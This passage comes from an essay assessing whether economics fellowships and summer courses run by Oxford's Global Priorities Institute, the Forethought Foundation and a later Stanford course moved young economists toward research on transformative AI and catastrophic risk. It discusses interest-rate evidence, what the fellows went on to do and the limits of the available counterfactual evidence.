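Another objection concerns what growth consists of. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI brought treatments that greatly extended life, for instance, people might save more now to afford them. Chow and colleagues considered models with new goods, but the size of this effect depends on goods that nobody has seen yet.

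### Rates and AI progress in 2026

AI has advanced a long way since the forum post. As of late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Companies are also investing heavily. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter 2026) reports that the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025 and that forecasts put the 2026 figure at about double.

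Real interest rates have risen much less. On 31 March 2026 Halperin put the 30-year US real rate at 2.75 per cent, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within its historical range. That is slightly below the 3 per cent in the table for ordinary growth. Halperin still thought very rapid growth was possible in the long run, but saw no sign that markets expected it within 5, 10 or perhaps even 20 years.

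News about AI does not seem to explain why estimates of the long-run real interest rate in the United States had risen by about one percentage point since 2020. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) added up the changes in these estimates over the three days around each major AI release and found a total fall of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. News about government borrowing accounted for about a fifth of the rise, and the rest remains unexplained.

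Andrews and Farboodi found that bond yields moved in the same direction. They studied 30 AI release dates between November 2022 and December 2025 and found that long-term yields fell around those dates, on average by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were largest for releases after which users of Metaculus, a forecasting site, expected general AI sooner. Under the simplest theory, good news about AI should have raised yields. Investors may have concluded that growth would be slower than they had thought or that an extreme outcome was less likely, but the theory may also be wrong about who buys bonds.

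In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), Caleb Maresca, a 2022 fellow, assumed that households' wealth when transformative AI arrives determines how much AI labour they control afterwards. In his model, households therefore compete to build up wealth beforehand, and interest rates rise substantially well before the technology exists. Maresca thanked Trammell, Halperin and Mazlish for comments. He could have met them through a fellowship, but the paper does not mention any programme.

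In a later paper Maresca reached the opposite result. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI could raise growth from 2 to 11 per cent while the safe interest rate fell to near zero. In Andrews and Farboodi's explanation, good news about AI enriches households that own risky assets, while the households whose demand sets the price of safe bonds expect to consume less. If that is right, real rates could stay low even when investors expect transformative AI, and low rates would not support the inference that Chow and colleagues draw from them. Their argument still shows what to expect if most people share in the gains, but it is uncertain whether they will.

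### Surveys, races and work outside AI

Trammell also wrote "Economic growth under transformative AI" with Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia. They reviewed models in which AI changes the growth of output per person and the share of income that goes to workers, both of which have long been fairly stable in rich countries. AI might, for example, make machines a closer substitute for labour. As Chow and colleagues note, the results vary widely with the assumptions. GPI published the survey as a working paper, but a GPI researcher and an established academic wrote it, so it is weak evidence about the programmes for students.

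Nicholas Emery-Xu, another 2022 fellow, estimated an input to such models. He, Tamay Besiroglu and Neil Thompson found that computer vision research using deep learning depended much more on capital, relative to researchers' labour, than earlier research technologies did. They calculated that growth would be three to eight times faster if research across the economy became equally dependent on capital. Emery-Xu's fellowship biography already listed work on machine learning and growth, so he probably did not take up the subject because of the fellowship. He has also worked with Andrew Park and Robert Trager on models of technology races in which rivals can give up safety for a better chance of winning. This work addresses the competition that Shulman thought was missing from Aschenbrenner's model.

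Bressler's prize-winning paper, "The mortality cost of carbon" (2021), added deaths from changes in temperature to a standard model of the climate and the economy. He estimated that 4,434 tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020, roughly what three and a half Americans emit in their lifetimes, would cause one extra death by 2100. Counting these deaths raised the estimated social cost of a tonne from $37 to $258. The fellowship came before the paper, but Bressler was already taking a doctorate in sustainable development, so he might well have written it anyway.

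In "Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data", a 2023 GPI working paper, David Rhys Bernard, Jojo Lee and Victor Yaneng Wang tested a method that uses early results to predict later ones. They applied it to nine long-running randomised trials in development economics and compared its predictions with the actual long-term results. The predictions were more precise than direct estimates but tended to be too low. Longtermists can use this approach to check some claims about lasting effects, although the trials ran for years rather than the centuries that longtermists' arguments concern.

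## Whether the programmes changed what economists work on

An economist who took an Oxford stipend in 2022 and works on AI today may already have been moving towards that field. Judging the programmes requires estimating their counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what participants did and what they would have done without the programme.

### What the summer students reported

The most direct evidence comes from Trammell's feedback survey of people who attended the Oxford summer course in 2022. Of the 24 who answered, six (25 per cent) wrote that the course had changed, or almost certainly had changed, some of their research plans, and another 12 wrote only that it may have. Ten attendees did not answer. If none of them changed their plans, the figure falls to 18 per cent of all 34 attendees, and if all ten did, it rises to 47 per cent. The lower end is the safer guess, because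 people who got little from a course are probably less likely to fill in a form about it.

The most common changes were more interest in growth theory, in economic theory rather than empirical work, in doing an economics PhD, and in explicitly longtermist research. Only the last is clearly what the Forethought Foundation was funding, although anyone studying transformative AI will need growth theory. Trammell did not break down the answers of the six, so some of them may only have decided to apply for a PhD.

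The answers are useful because respondents knew what they had planned before they came, which an outsider can't know. But they responded within about four weeks of the last lecture, before most could have acted on a new plan. Trammell later ran a follow-up survey and linked to a summary of it, along with the 2023 feedback, when advertising a new course at Stanford. The figures above don't draw on the follow-up or the 2023 feedback. The follow-up is the best place to start in judging the course, because by then attendees could report what they had done as well as what they intended.

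### What the fellows went on to do

The published lists of 2019 and 2022 fellows contain 29 people who were wholly or partly economists. At least eight of them, or 28 per cent, have since worked on AI or catastrophic risk: Basil Halperin, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Caleb Maresca, David Rhys Bernard, Zoë Hitzig, Zach Freitas-Groff, Brian Jabarian and Philip Trammell.

This count is a minimum and can't be used as a success rate. Anyone looking for economists who work on AI would find these eight first, so they are weak evidence about the other 21. The others include Eric Donald, who was already studying taxes and automation in 2022, Nicholas Otis, who was taking a PhD in health economics, and many of the fellows who started in development economics. A fair estimate would require following all 29 and counting those who stayed in development or behavioural economics as carefully as those who left.

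The eight also do quite different things. Halperin is an assistant professor who studies monetary economics and AI, according to the University of Virginia's *Basil Halperin*. As a fellow, Hitzig worked on public goods and social insurance, though she had also written about algorithms and big data. She later became a research scientist at OpenAI, according to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet. By 2026 she was at the Anthropic Institute and due to become an assistant professor, according to the Johns Hopkins School of Government and Policy's *Zoë Hitzig*. Her recent papers cover how people use ChatGPT and how concentrated economic power can lead to concentrated political power.

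Jabarian has moved from behavioural economics to the effects of AI on work and markets. In a paper with Luca Henkel, Jabarian reports a field experiment in which an AI conducted job interviews by voice. This research concerns AI systems that firms use now, and it has no obvious connection to extinction or explosive growth. A stricter count would exclude Jabarian, and Hitzig would be a borderline case.

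Two of the eight now help decide who gets grants. Freitas-Groff, who studied the value of long-term policy effects as a fellow, investigates AI grants at Longview Philanthropy. Longview's *Dr Zach Freitas-Groff* lists the Forethought Foundation as one of three sources of support during the PhD. Bernard is a programme officer at Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy, and works on building the field of global catastrophic risks. Neither job adds directly to the academic research that GPI and the foundation wanted more of, but by funding other people's work, a grantmaker may do more for that research than a single professor could.

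Trammell's subject has changed too. In 2019 he was studying charitable trusts that would grow for centuries, and he is now a senior researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. In August 2026 he and three colleagues estimated that official statistics understate US economic growth by about 0.3 percentage points, because they leave out most of the income that the chip designer Nvidia generates in the country. But he worked at GPI and taught the summer course, so his career is poor evidence of what the programmes did for people from outside.

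Leopold Aschenbrenner belongs in neither group. Trammell supervised him, but there is no known record that he was a fellow or took the course. Benzell and Fradkin say in *Basil Halperin*, an interview for their podcast on the economics of AI, that the economist Tyler Cowen advised Aschenbrenner against an academic career in economics.

GPI also hoped that its visitors would become staff. One 2019 fellow, the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson, joined as a postdoc in August 2021. Neither of GPI's first two economics postdocs appears on the 2019 list, though they could have visited without becoming returning fellows.

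### The Stanford course

According to the Forethought Foundation's *Topics in Economic Theory & Global Prioritization*, the foundation hoped to run the Oxford course again after skipping 2024. Trammell instead took the idea to Stanford, where he had become a postdoc at the Digital Economy Lab. "The Economics of Transformative AI" ran there from 16 to 29 August 2025 in a similar format, and he described much of the content as an extension of the Oxford lectures on AI. AI and growth had taken up one lecture in Oxford in 2022, but at Stanford the whole first week was about how AI fits into models of growth, first through the automation of production and then through the automation of research. The second week covered finance, inequality, AI safety, governance and the trade-off between growth and existential risk.

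The Stanford Digital Economy Lab counted 48 students:

| Background of those who attended in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| In, or about to start, an economics PhD | 32 |
| In a computer science PhD | 1 |
| Research or research assistance at a university or think tank | 13 |
| Undergraduates | 2 |

Two-thirds of the students were in or about to start economics PhDs, compared with just under half in Oxford in 2022. Trammell had therefore largely fixed the earlier problem of undergraduates struggling with graduate-level lectures. He gave most of the lectures, and Zachary Mazlish, Halperin's co-author on interest rates, gave some. Guests included the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Chad Jones, who had given GPI's annual economics lecture in 2020–21. The reading on AI governance included models of technology races by Emery-Xu and others.

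A large majority of the students said they would strongly recommend the course. They asked for more time to meet one another and share research ideas, as the Oxford students had. They also wanted a clearer link between the effects of AI observable in particular jobs today and models of how very advanced AI might affect a whole economy. And they asked for an introductory session on AI to match the opening weekend on economics, which suggests that the course reached at least some economists who knew little about the technology.

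This does not show that the course changed their direction, because students who apply for two weeks on transformative AI are already interested in it, more clearly so than those who applied for Trammell's broader Oxford course. The Stanford course does show that the teaching could outlast the institutions that first hosted it, at least for a year. Tuition was free, but funding was uncertain from the start. When Trammell invited applications, he named no funder, could not yet promise to cover anyone's food, lodging or travel, and did not rule out cancelling. The lab did not run the course in summer 2026 and gave no reason, though it still collects the names of people who want to hear about a similar programme.

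### Interests that came before the fellowship

Halperin does not mention Oxford when he explains how he came to study AI. He told Benzell and Fradkin that he read the futurist Ray Kurzweil's book on the singularity in high school and assumed he had a few decades to work on other things. When OpenAI released GPT-3, an early large language model, in the summer of 2020, he "freaked out a little bit for a week or two" and gradually began to work on AI. He became a fellow two years later.

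Emery-Xu's history is even longer, according to his CV. He worked as Trammell's research assistant in 2019 on the survey of growth under transformative AI. In summer 2020, as a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he began a project on measuring how AI research turns labour and capital into results, and he gave a talk on it there that August. The project was probably the start of his later paper with Besiroglu and Thompson. By the time he became a Global Priorities Fellow in 2022, he had also joined a research group at MIT and spent a summer at Stanford modelling races to build advanced technology.

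The stipend is very unlikely to have been decisive for Emery-Xu either. He received £5,000 from the fellowship in both 2022 and 2023, and in each of those years he also received $51,000 from Open Philanthropy under a scheme for early-career work on the long-term future. Bernard, too, was already interested, and listed long-term forecasting and "empirical global priorities research" in his 2022 biography.

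Hitzig, Jabarian, Freitas-Groff and Maresca are more promising cases, because their biographies as fellows did not mention AI's effects on the economy. But AI changed enormously in the meantime, and many economists with no connection to these programmes turned to it too. In July 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab announced that 16 Nobel laureates had joined a call to prepare for AI's transformation of the economy. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* put the whole group at nearly 200 economists and technology leaders. A behavioural economist who held a fellowship in 2019 and runs experiments on AI in 2026 may have responded to the same events as everyone else.

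Young economists also have ordinary career reasons to work on the economics of AI. Halperin described the field as full of "low hanging fruit", since economists can put ideas already worked out in other fields into economic terms. Ambitious young researchers tend to notice such opportunities even without funding.

### Getting there sooner

The best reply is that a programme can be worthwhile even if it persuades nobody to take up a new subject. Someone already curious about AI may lack the right models, a supervisor who takes the question seriously, or a colleague to write with. Training and contacts can help that person write a first good paper a year or two sooner, or keep them interested during a long PhD on something else.

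The paper on interest rates fits this account best. Halperin had been thinking about AI since 2020, and the paper's first version appeared soon after the Oxford course. The connections also lasted. Halperin spent a year as a postdoc at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, where Trammell also worked. According to Halperin's entry in RePEc, an economics research database, the two men co-wrote a working paper called "Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI". The course brought them together for two weeks, though they might have met anyway, since few economists worked on transformative AI in 2022.

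If the programmes brought eight economists to the subject two years early, they added 16 years of research. Recruiting a single economist who would otherwise have spent a 30-year career on something else would add 30. Bringing someone to the subject early is therefore worth less than recruiting someone who would never have worked on it, unless the early years count for much more than the later ones. They might for AI, because a paper on its risks in 2023 had far fewer competitors, and more time to influence what others did, than one in 2026.

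Still, Emery-Xu's history suggests that some of the most useful contacts came from outside the formal programmes. He met Trammell through a research assistant job three years before his fellowship. Aschenbrenner's paper also grew out of individual supervision. If those cases are typical, a funder with a limited budget might do better to pay a few good students to work closely with an economist than to give small stipends to several dozen.

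### What GPI counted

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) could have tested some of this itself, but it admitted in its 2021 review that it had no agreed quantitative measures of progress, even towards near-term goals such as getting other academics to work on relevant topics. It used what it called crude indicators, such as the number of papers published, which don't measure a paper's quality, importance or influence. GPI began designing better measures that year, but when its research manager resigned, it paused the project until it could hire a replacement. There is no known record of finished measures.

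On its farewell page, the Global Priorities Institute sorted the economics publications of its staff, affiliates and outside contributors by topic. It listed four under existential and catastrophic risk and five under the risks and opportunities of AI, compared with 12 under normative economics, which covers questions such as how to discount the future. So even the economists closest to GPI published mostly on topics other than catastrophic risk and AI. But the list leaves out much of what former fellows published elsewhere, and it can't show what any of the authors would have written without GPI.

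GPI reported a clearer result for its predoctoral programme. Its former predocs won 14 places at well-known institutions, including two each at Chicago and the London School of Economics and one each at Berkeley, Stanford and MIT. Candidates for an economics PhD need research experience and a good reference, so the programme may well have helped. But GPI did not report how many people took part, and strong candidates might have won places after a predoctoral job elsewhere.

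The placements also do not show what the predocs now study. In an early call for applications, GPI required applicants to intend to pursue an academic career in global priorities research and discouraged those heading for mainstream development economics, so it was selecting for the interest it hoped to see later. At least one former predoc, Maxime Cugnon de Sévricourt, became a fellow in 2022 while taking a PhD at Georgetown. His Forethought Foundation biography listed his interests as macroeconomics and political economy and did not mention AI or existential risk.

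GPI could easily have run a better test by looking up applicants' work five years later. Everyone who applied for the summer visit described their research interests, so GPI had a record of what both accepted and rejected applicants planned to do. Rejected applicants are an imperfect comparison, because the selectors presumably turned down the people who seemed less able or less interested.

The 2022 summer course offers a fairer comparison, between those who attended and those who were accepted but didn't. Of the 46 people Trammell accepted, 12 never came, several of them because of clashing dates, which have little to do with how much someone cares about AI. But with groups of 34 and 12, and about half of all 46 people ending up in work on AI or existential risk, the two rates would have to differ by about 33 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. If the course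 moved one student in five into this work, a single year's data would probably not show it. An organiser who wants an answer would have to keep the same records for several cohorts and combine them.
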